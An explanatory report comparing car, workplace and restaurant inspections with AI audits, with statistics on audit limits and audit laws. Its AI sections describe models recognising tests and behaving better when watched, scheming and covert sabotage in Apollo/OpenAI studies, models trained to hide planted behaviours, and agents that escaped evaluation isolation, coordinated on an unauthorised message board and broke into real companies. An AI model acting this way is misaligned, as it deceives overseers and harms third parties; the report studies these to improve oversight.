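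The bias should be largest for crashes that do the most damage to the lorry, and the figures fit that pattern. Accidents involving only the lorry rose more than collisions, in which the towed vehicle may have been a car. Fatal accidents more than tripled, from 15 to 52 in an average two-day period.

The bias probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because damaged lorries are off the road in every state but the rise varied between states. It was smaller where lorries were more likely to face another inspection soon, and where drivers could not predict the number of inspections from the day of the week. Liang calculates that accidents would rise by 52% after an inspection under a very predictable schedule and fall by 6% under a very unpredictable one. The 6% fall is for an extreme case, more than five standard deviations from the average state.

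Even if drivers do relax after an inspection, that would not prove that roadside inspections make roads more dangerous. Liang's total of 1,803 extra accidents a year comes from comparing drivers who have just been inspected with drivers who may be careful because they expect an inspection. Without any inspections, all of them might drive less carefully. In the American regulator's own model, cited by the National Academies, roadside inspections prevented 12,667 crashes in 2003. Neither figure comes from comparing roads with and without inspections.

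### Electronic logs for lorry drivers

Drivers can also respond to monitoring by breaking a different rule. American law limits how long lorry drivers may work, mainly to prevent accidents caused by fatigue. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which are easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all have had to use an electronic device that is much harder to manipulate. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, the Department of Transportation predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

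Compliance improved a great deal. In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers Scott, Balthrop and Miller describe an early analysis of drivers who own their lorries. Inspectors found deliberate violations of the hours rules in 10.6% of these drivers' inspections before the mandate, 8.0% in the first months after it began, and 6.0% after April 2018, when strict enforcement started.

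The journal version, *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), compared small firms with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. Firms with a single lorry had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at the large firms, and may have increased.

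The likely explanation is that most of these drivers earn more when they cover more distance. Suppose a driver used to drive 12 hours a day at an average of 55 miles an hour but wrote down only the 11 hours the law allows. With the device recording his hours, he has to average 60 to cover the same 660 miles legally in 11 hours. He complies with the limit on hours, but he may be more likely to crash. Criminologists call this offence displacement.

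The crash figures alone are weak evidence against the mandate. Accidents involving lorries and buses kill more than 4,000 people a year in the United States, so the official forecast of 26 fewer deaths amounts to a reduction of well under 1%. Elking (2022) found no reduction in road deaths, but researchers would probably have found none even if the forecast was right. The rise in unsafe driving is more informative because it is large and happened mainly at the firms that had to change. Scott and colleagues also adjusted their early results for the volume of freight and the number of registered firms, so a busier year on the roads is unlikely to explain all of the rise.

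The obvious remedy is to make speeding harder or less worthwhile. FMCSA's *Supporting America’s Truck Drivers* (2026) reports that the federal lorry safety agency has withdrawn a proposal to require speed limiters, arguing that lorries are a hazard when they travel more slowly than the traffic around them. The agency has begun two pilot programmes to test whether drivers are safer with more control over their schedules, which is similar to what the three researchers recommended. It has also kept an exemption from the logging rule for lorries built before 2000.

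### How long exhaust repairs last

Exhaust tests measure the pollution itself, so passing one should be more closely related to harm than passing a brake or logbook inspection. California's Smog Check programme requires cars that emit too much to be repaired and retested. Mérel, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Cars on crutches*, estimated that 41% of the emissions reduction from these repairs had disappeared by the next inspection, normally two years later.

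If the loss was steady, cars kept about 80% of the reduction on average over the two years, compared with the 60% assumed in the earlier worked example for brakes and tyres. But if garages often adjusted an engine just well enough to pass, much of the loss may have come in the first few weeks, in which case the average would be closer to 59%.

In *Technology and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Programs Over Time*, Sanders and Sandler used Californian records from 1998 to 2012 to test whether each county's air was cleaner on days when more cars had just been repaired and retested. The air was cleaner after repairs to older cars, but repairs to newer cars had no significant effect on local pollution.

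Newer engines have better emission controls, so a faulty one usually pollutes less than a faulty older one, and repairing it removes less pollution. Such a small improvement would also be hard to detect in air polluted by many other sources. An exhaust programme can therefore become less useful as old cars leave the road, even if as many cars fail inspection and are repaired as before.

Many cars pass that should have failed. In 2001 the National Research Council found that most American states were getting half or less of the emission reductions they expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Seeks Reforms for Smog Check Program* (2001). California checks its programme by stopping cars and retesting them at the roadside. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair, which runs Smog Check, blames the extra roadside failures on improper inspections and repairs that did not last. In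 its 2026 report, the bureau found more roadside failures among cars certified by test stations that had lost their licences than by stations in good standing. It estimated that a better programme might have removed another 44 tons of pollutants a day in 2025.

### Bribes in Mexico City

Some of the improper inspections were fraudulent. A California official told the Los Angeles Times that a tester could put the probe in a clean car's exhaust and issue the certificate for a dirty one (*‘Widespread fraud’ in California’s smog test program*).

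Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, measured this kind of fraud in Mexico City. A technician who takes a bribe enters the customer's details into the computer but tests a cleaner car, known as a donor. If he uses the same donor for several customers in a row, their readings will be much more alike than readings from different cars should be. Oliva looked for this pattern in the test records and estimated that at least 9.6% of owners of old cars paid bribes of about $20 to pass.

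These bribes bias the official figures in the programme's favour. The city records that a car met the limit, though it may be as dirty as before. Owners who face expensive repairs have the most to gain from a bribe, so the fraud probably lets through some of the cars that are most important to catch.

An inspectorate can make the donor trick harder by reading a car's on-board computer instead of measuring its exhaust, as California's inspectors mainly do for cars built since 2000. The result then depends less on the technician's honesty and more on the manufacturer's software.

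### The Volkswagen software that recognised the test

Volkswagen used such software to cheat on the laboratory test that regulators require a new model to pass before it goes on sale. In the test, the car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the emission controls properly during the test but reduced them on the road. There, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, according to a notice the Environmental Protection Agency sent the company in September 2015.

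The test equipment worked correctly, and nobody had bribed an inspector. Running the same test more often or on more cars would only have produced more passes.

Researchers exposed the difference without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It expected American models to be cleaner because the rules were stricter, and it paid a team at West Virginia University to find out. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit. Both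 Volkswagens had passed the team's laboratory tests.

Cars on the road climb hills and accelerate harder than they do in a laboratory, so a gap like this does not prove cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used to cheat.

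Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, estimated that the extra pollution caused about 59 early deaths in the United States between 2008 and 2015, with a range from 10 to 150. They used models of how pollution spreads and affects health, because individual deaths cannot be traced to particular cars. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass a test on the road as well as in the laboratory. The road test is harder for software to recognise because traffic and weather vary.

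### Workplaces just above and below a cutoff

Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used OSHA's lists of dangerous workplaces to study inspections. OSHA targeted a workplace only if its past injury rate was above a cutoff, so they could study inspections without a lottery.

Their method is called regression discontinuity. Suppose the cutoff is a past rate of 10 injuries per 100 workers. A factory with a rate of 10.1 goes on the list and one with a rate of 9.9 does not, but the two are otherwise likely to be very similar. The researchers first check that the chance of inspection jumps at the cutoff, say from 20% to 50%.

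They then look at injuries in a later year. Workplaces with higher past rates will generally have more injuries later too, so a graph of later injuries against past ones slopes upward. If inspections prevent injuries, the line should drop suddenly at the cutoff. Suppose it drops from 6.0 to 5.7 injuries per 100 workers. Only 30 in every 100 workplaces had an inspection because of the cutoff, so they must account for the whole difference, and the effect of one inspection is

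0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1 injury per 100 workers

This version of the method is called "fuzzy", because the cutoff changes the chance of an inspection without deciding it completely.

Regression to the mean does not distort the comparison, because workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had almost equally bad years. The method would fail if many employers kept their reported injuries just below the cutoff to stay off the list, but they could do this reliably only if they knew the cutoff when they reported.

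Li and Singleton found that inspections reduced injuries serious enough to cause time off, restricted work or a job transfer, but only in the calendar year after the inspection cycle. They found no effect on other injuries. The reduction was clearer in manufacturing than in health services, which fits the Norwegian trial in home care.

The short duration is harder to reconcile with the Californian experiment, in which the benefit lasted at least five years. Managers near the cutoff may have lost interest in safety once the inspector had gone. But the method relies mainly on workplaces close to the cutoff, which leaves less data, so a fall of around 9% in a single later year would be easy to miss. Some workplaces just below the cutoff one year will have been above it the next. If OSHA then inspected them, the two groups would become more alike, and a lasting benefit would seem to fade.

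The result also describes only workplaces near the cutoff, not the most dangerous ones, where Johnson and colleagues expected inspections to prevent more injuries.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade to display in the window. Inspectors gave an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to favour restaurants with better grades. They compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the grades reduced admissions by 20%.

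This became a well-known example of better compliance leading to less harm. Customers could punish a dirty restaurant without waiting for an official to fine it, and the benefit appeared in hospital records, which restaurants and inspectors could not influence.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, added more hospital data and illnesses that doctors must report by law, and found no reliable evidence that grades had reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had occurred in the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced grades. Hospital admissions there were unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway, whereas the rest of the state had no such peak.

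They tested this by applying the same method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed their restaurant grading, and found the same apparent benefit. This is strong evidence that the original estimate reflected the end of the outbreak, although the grades may still have had an effect too small to detect.

The rise in scores does not prove that kitchens became cleaner either, because inspectors may have marked more generously. A restaurant that would once have scored 88 may get 90 when those two points decide the letter grade posted in its window. Some of the improvement was probably real, since owners had a new reason to clean, but the scores cannot be used to tell how much. Extra visits in the Hamilton trial had not raised compliance.

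Outbreaks also make illness a much noisier measure than car crashes. One contaminated batch of eggs can make hundreds of people ill, so cases of food poisoning are not independent. If cases came in groups of 20, the total would vary by chance about 4.5 times (√20) as much as it would with the same number of separate cases, and researchers would need 20 times as many cases to detect the same effect.

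## How inspecting a learned system differs from inspecting a car or a factory

A learned system is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is close to what its developer wants. An AI audit is an independent check of such a system, or of its developer, against stated criteria. Like a car inspection, an audit prevents harm directly only if auditors find the faults that cause harm, the developer repairs them, and the repairs last until the next check. Each of these steps works differently for a learned system.

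### Changes between inspections

A tyre loses tread with every mile, but a model's weights do not wear out. If a developer stores them today, they will be exactly the same in ten years.

The model is only one part of the system that people use. Suppose an insurer uses a model to answer customers' questions, and an auditor finds it safe. A month later the insurer gives the model a tool for paying claims. The weights are the same, but a mistake that used to produce a wrong answer can now send money to the wrong person. The insurer might also rewrite the instructions the model receives before each conversation, or customers might discover a phrasing that gets any claim approved. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

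Developers also replace the models themselves. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of how capable each model is. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models in turn ranked first, for a median of about seven weeks. With annual inspections, about seven models would therefore take the lead between one inspection and the next. Some led by margins within the index's uncertainty, so not every change of leader was a clear advance.

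A single developer's releases are a better guide to how long an audit stays current than changes in the leading model, because a rival's new model doesn't alter the one already inspected. In Epoch's data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 by the end of May 2026, or about one every nine weeks. At that rate, a yearly audit of the newest version would be current for only about 17% of the year, whereas the car repair in the earlier worked example lasted for 60% of the interval between inspections. This comparison slightly understates the value of AI audits, because some customers keep using older versions and a new version may keep its predecessor's repairs, although an auditor would have to test the new version to know whether it had.

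A fixed interval suits cars because wear depends largely on time and distance. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors periodically examine slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and carry out an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts. They also suggest that audit findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold, much as if a car's certificate expired whenever somebody changed the brakes.

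### The same flaw in every copy

A bald tyre on one car is little evidence about the tyres on another, but copies of a model have identical weights and so share every flaw in them. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a dangerous defect, and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding each one. About 500 dangerous cars will remain, and chance will rarely change that number by more than about 30. If 1,000 copies of a model share one flaw and auditors have a 50% chance of finding it, there is an even chance that all 1,000 copies will keep the flaw or that none will. The average is 500 in both cases, but only the regulator of cars can rely on a result close to it.

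A shared model is also easier to repair. If a developer runs the model on its own computers, it can replace the faulty version for every user at once, whereas a car inspectorate has to get every owner to a garage. But some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and then each person with a copy decides whether to replace it. Epoch's data lists two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code, as examples. If the flaw is that the model will help with something harmful, the people most likely to misuse it have the most reason to keep the old copy, much as teenagers who were refused tobacco at one shop went elsewhere.

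Identical copies are also a problem for researchers. A study comparing the harm from audited and unaudited models would have only as many independent cases as there are separate models, however many people used them. The Massachusetts tobacco study had the same weakness.

### No list of parts

A car inspector checks a list of parts, and engineers know roughly how each part can cause a crash. A factory inspector can look for unguarded machines or measure chimney emissions. A language model has no known part that an inspector could measure to find out whether it will give dangerous advice. Researchers can read some of what happens inside a model, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to replace watching what it does. Auditors therefore mostly sample the model's behaviour by giving it tasks or questions and judging its responses.

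It is often unclear how an AI model's test result relates to harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, discusses this in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). A model that does well in a hacking exercise may be able to attack real companies, or it may only be good at puzzles. A biology quiz may measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or just whether it knows textbook microbiology. With cars, investigators can at least examine wrecks to estimate the share of crashes caused by defects. A similar estimate for AI would require investigators to examine many harmful incidents and decide which ones auditors could have foreseen.

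### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose auditors run 10,000 tests and the model passes all of them. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 10,000 clean tests, it gives an upper limit on p of 0.03% with 95% confidence.

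A failure rate of 0.03% would still mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true number could be zero, because 0.03% is an upper limit, but auditors would need 300 million clean tests to lower that limit to one failure in 100 million uses. Whether 30,000 failures are acceptable depends on what a failure is. Giving 30,000 people a wrong opening time would do little harm, but the same number of failures would be intolerable if each one helped somebody build a weapon.

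Anthropic has found a real failure rarer than this. In 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got access to the internet and, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, found six connected with break-ins at real organisations, or about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a batch of 10,000 would have contained no such run about 65% of the time. An auditor with a clean batch could correctly have reported an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, but would have been wrong to conclude that the problem did not exist.

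The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. Tests that are too alike are not independent. Auditors might reach 10,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and running each 100 times. If the model always passes or always fails a given scenario, they have only 100 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3%, or up to 3 million failures in 100 million uses.

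Tests that leave out part of real use can mislead even more. Suppose 1% of real conversations are in a language that the auditors didn't test, and the model fails in half of them. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, or 500,000 failures in 100 million uses, although it passed every test. More tests of the same kind would lower the calculated limit on the failure rate, but the actual rate would still be 0.5%.

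### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the tests it recognises provide no evidence about ordinary use. If it recognised 9,000 of the 10,000 tests, only the other 1,000 would count, and the limit would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put models in situations where covert behaviour, such as lying or sabotaging work, would help them achieve a goal (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). The models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers could count how often it mentioned being tested. Between an early and a late version of a model from one OpenAI training run, the share of reasoning that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to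 20.6%. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, the model did not have to be programmed to recognise tests.

Apollo then used counterfactual tests to show that reasoning about being tested made o3, an OpenAI model, less likely to act covertly. Some of its good behaviour therefore came from being tested. OpenAI also warns of this in its account of the project.

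A test can still be useful when a model recognises it, because the models often misjudged what a test was for and sometimes misbehaved even when they had judged correctly. The 20.6% figure may be too low, however, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo also expected later models to recognise tests more often than these ones from 2025. In July 2026 Apollo reported in a further paper that the training used for commercial models increases reward-seeking, meaning that a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour has become less common in the leading models, which could mean that they have become safer or only that they have become better at pleasing graders.

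Auditors can respond by making tests more realistic. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes research by Needham and colleagues in which models and people largely agreed about which scenarios looked real. Auditors could therefore drop scenarios that people rate as staged, though a model may still notice signs that people miss. Auditors could also examine records of ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise.

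### Faulty tests

An auditor's tests may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of programming skill, contains 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, the model has to correct a fault in a program, and it succeeds if the program passes automatic checks that the model cannot see. The test measures ability, not safety, but OpenAI also uses measures of ability to decide what precautions a model needs. SWE-bench Verified looked unusually trustworthy because three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the test in 2024.

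In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability. Its researchers had audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems were seriously flawed. In one, the hidden checks required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct program with a different name would fail. Other checks required features that were not in the problem descriptions.

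About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a perfect programmer might score only about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. They may have got some of those points from memory, because every model OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, which it must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the researchers had considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the program's later release notes.

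OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Many checks were again too strict, but others were too lax and passed unfinished work. Engineers named lax checks as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents did so in only 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had marked as suspicious, so the rest may contain more faults.

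Whether a lax check or a strict one is more dangerous depends on what the test is for. If auditors want to know whether a model behaves safely, a lax check is worse, because it passes a model that should fail. If they want to know whether a model has a dangerous skill, a strict check is worse, because it makes the model look less capable than it is, and the developer may then take too few precautions.

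### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how much inspectors miss by giving them an object with a known defect. For example, they could send a car with a cracked brake hose to a hundred garages. AI researchers have begun to test auditors this way.

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model to exploit known biases in the automatic scoring that developers use to train models, and to conceal that objective. Four other teams tried to find the objective without being told what it was, and three succeeded. According to Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An outside auditor who can only chat with a model is in much the same position as that team.

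Four teams are too few to measure anything precisely, and a team cannot search again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could start afresh each time. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and then trained them not to admit to these behaviours. One model flattered every user, one subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and one gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally.

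The investigator, a version of Claude, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many opening passages for the model under investigation to continue, and the continuations sometimes revealed what that model had learned.

Methods that used the model's internals did worse than the best methods that used only its output. One of the internal methods, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

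Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The investigator found it most often in models that had learned it from written descriptions and received the weaker training in concealment, succeeding in 51.3% of attempts on average across the tools. For models that had learned it from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these kinds of model a naturally flawed one would resemble.

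Repeating an audit helps less than you would expect from its average success rate. If every attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five attempts would find the flaw 89% of the time. But some flaws were easy to find and others very hard. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but in one set of models it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Five more attempts with chat would probably miss that bias too, whereas a different tool found it in 15 of 16.

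Real audits may have lower success rates than these. The investigator was told that there was something to find, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer would soon ignore a real auditor who reported ten flaws when at most one existed. Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than flaws that develop gradually in training. However, the investigator was a small model released in 2025, and a more capable one with more time might do much better.

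### Tests that reached real organisations

Unlike a brake test, a test of whether a model can break into computers can put other people at risk, because the model must be allowed to try. Developers therefore relax some of its safeguards and rely on isolating it from the internet. In 2026 that isolation failed at two companies.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when run as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents got around the controls, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. An independent investigation by METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 had exchanged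 more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They were trying to work out how to get past the evaluation.

OpenAI had a chance to stop this when a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the alarm to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, but decided that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into a Modal Labs customer's systems and into a user's account at another service.

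OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model got onto the internet during a test run with an outside company's equipment and broke into a real organisation's systems. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. The tests were meant to take place in isolated, fictional environments, and *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the breaches to a misconfigured test. It also reports that the three Claude models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. A clean result for one model would therefore have been poor evidence about another, even from the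 same developer.

These incidents were a form of the harm that such tests exist to prevent, so they should be weighed against the benefits of more testing. At Anthropic's rate of one affected run in 23,500, the 300 million tests in the earlier calculation would include nearly 13,000 affected runs. That figure applies only if all of them are hacking tests with equally poor isolation, and most tests of a chatbot's answers carry no such risk. Isolating hacking tests better and stopping them when an alarm goes off would sacrifice less than giving them up altogether.

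### Repairs that change other behaviour

Developers usually repair a model by training it further, which changes weights that the model also uses for other things, whereas replacing a car's brake pads does not affect its headlamps.

Apollo and OpenAI tried such a repair on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, by training them to apply written rules against deception. Covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% of o3's responses and from 8.7% to 0.3% of o4-mini's. The researchers trained the models on a narrow range of situations but saw the improvement across 26 quite different tests.

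The repair also raised the share of responses that mentioned being tested, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini, so the models may partly have learned to behave well in tests. If these figures cover the same tests as the figures for covert behaviour, responses that mentioned a test can explain at most about a third of the fall in covert behaviour for o3 and two-thirds for o4-mini. Those limits assume that every such response would otherwise have been covert. The models could also have recognised tests without saying so, which could explain more of the fall.

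The repair also weakened slightly when the researchers gave o4-mini further training in skills such as programming. Although this training was meant only to add skills, covert behaviour rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, which was still far below the original 8.7%.

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. When the researchers trained a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, it became much more likely to act covertly in matters unrelated to the successor. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues) also found that training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave much more widely. After any repair, an auditor would therefore need to repeat all the tests, not just the one the model failed. European car inspectors usually do less, since a retest mainly covers the defects that caused the failure.

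### Copies, replays and stored records

Repeating all the tests is at least much easier than with a car. Auditors can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the copies don't wear out between tests. Sheshadri and colleagues audited each of 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. Fosser's trial needed about 204,000 cars and took four years.

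Researchers can detect small effects if they have enough runs of a model. Suppose a repair halves a model's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. By the method used in the crash calculations, researchers would need about 47,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic had three times that number stored from its hacking evaluations alone.

Researchers can also replay a situation, which is impossible with a car crash. They can give a model exactly the same conversation before and after a repair and compare what it does. Differences between users therefore cannot confound the result, as differences between careful and careless owners can with cars.

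One replay proves little, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same request well once and badly the next time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that small changes in wording can also alter results, and that outside assessors need nearly the same version of the model and full details of the original test, which are often hard to get. Large replications are also expensive, even if each run is cheap.

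Stored records let auditors look for a problem that nobody had thought of at the time. Anthropic found its three incidents in old test runs, the earliest of them months after it happened. A car keeps no comparable record of every journey. But a record of what a model did usually doesn't show what happened as a result. If a chatbot gives somebody dangerous medical advice, the developer has the conversation but usually cannot tell whether the person followed the advice or became ill.

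## Audit laws for AI and what is known of their effects

Governments have begun to require AI audits, but nobody appears to have measured whether these laws reduce harm. New York City has enforced the first such law only since July 2023, and the evidence from there is about compliance, mostly how many employers publish the required documents.

The table compares six sets of rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and made Illinois the first American state to require yearly audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, contains two different checks. In both texts, a developer's framework is the document in which it explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

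| Rules | Who is checked | How often | Against what | By whom, and who pays | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use software to select people for jobs or promotions | Yearly | No pass mark | An independent auditor, usually paid by the employer or the software's seller | Fines of $500 to $1,500 for using an unaudited tool, but none for a bad result |
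| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yearly | The act's duties and any codes of conduct the company has joined | A firm that the company chooses and pays | A written response within a month, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the act |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that develop the systems | Before sale and after substantial changes | The act's requirements | Often the company itself, otherwise an outside body at the company's expense | No sale, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
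| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly from 2028 | The act, including the developer's own framework | A firm that the developer chooses and pays | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, audits | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yearly | The developer's own framework | A firm that the developer chooses and pays | Fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation |
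| FRONTIER Act, assessments | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | At least every six months | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | A federally licensed organisation that the developer hires | A report to the Commerce Department, which can suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent |

### New York City's bias audits

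New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might sue under other laws.

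For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13, less than 5% in both cases. The rest may not have been breaking the law, because it applies only where the software largely determines the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. If a manager gives the software's score no more weight than the interview, the employer may not need an audit. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover, which is what Wright and colleagues mean by "null compliance".

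Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have produced similar results for different groups, or employers with bad results may have published nothing. Such employers had a good reason to decide that the law did not cover their software, because the fine for not publishing was small and the city was unlikely to impose it.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) shows how unlikely the city was to detect violations. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so they seldom know to complain. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

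No study appears to have tested whether discrimination fell after the law took effect. Researchers could not determine this from the published ratios even if every employer complied, because a ratio of 0.7 may mean that the tool is biased or that the applicants had different qualifications, and the audits don't cover age or disability. The low publication rate also limits how much the law could have reduced discrimination. If 5% of employers using these tools had them audited, and each audit removed half of the tool's discrimination, the total would fall by about 2.5%.

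### European audits and self-assessments

The Digital Services Act is not specifically about AI, but it covers large platforms, which mostly use learned systems to choose what people see. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has met each of its duties, and the company must answer any recommendations. One duty is to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to children. This standard comes from outside the company, but it is much looser than a legal limit on chimney smoke, because the law does not specify how much risk is too much. The auditor can check whether the company assessed the risk carefully and did what it promised, but may still be unable to tell whether children are safer.

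The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. They would be hard to use in a study of harm, because only about two dozen services are large enough to need an audit and most of them came under the law at about the same time. Researchers could compare the same platforms inside and outside Europe, but a company that makes its software safer for children in Europe may make the same changes everywhere, which would hide the benefit.

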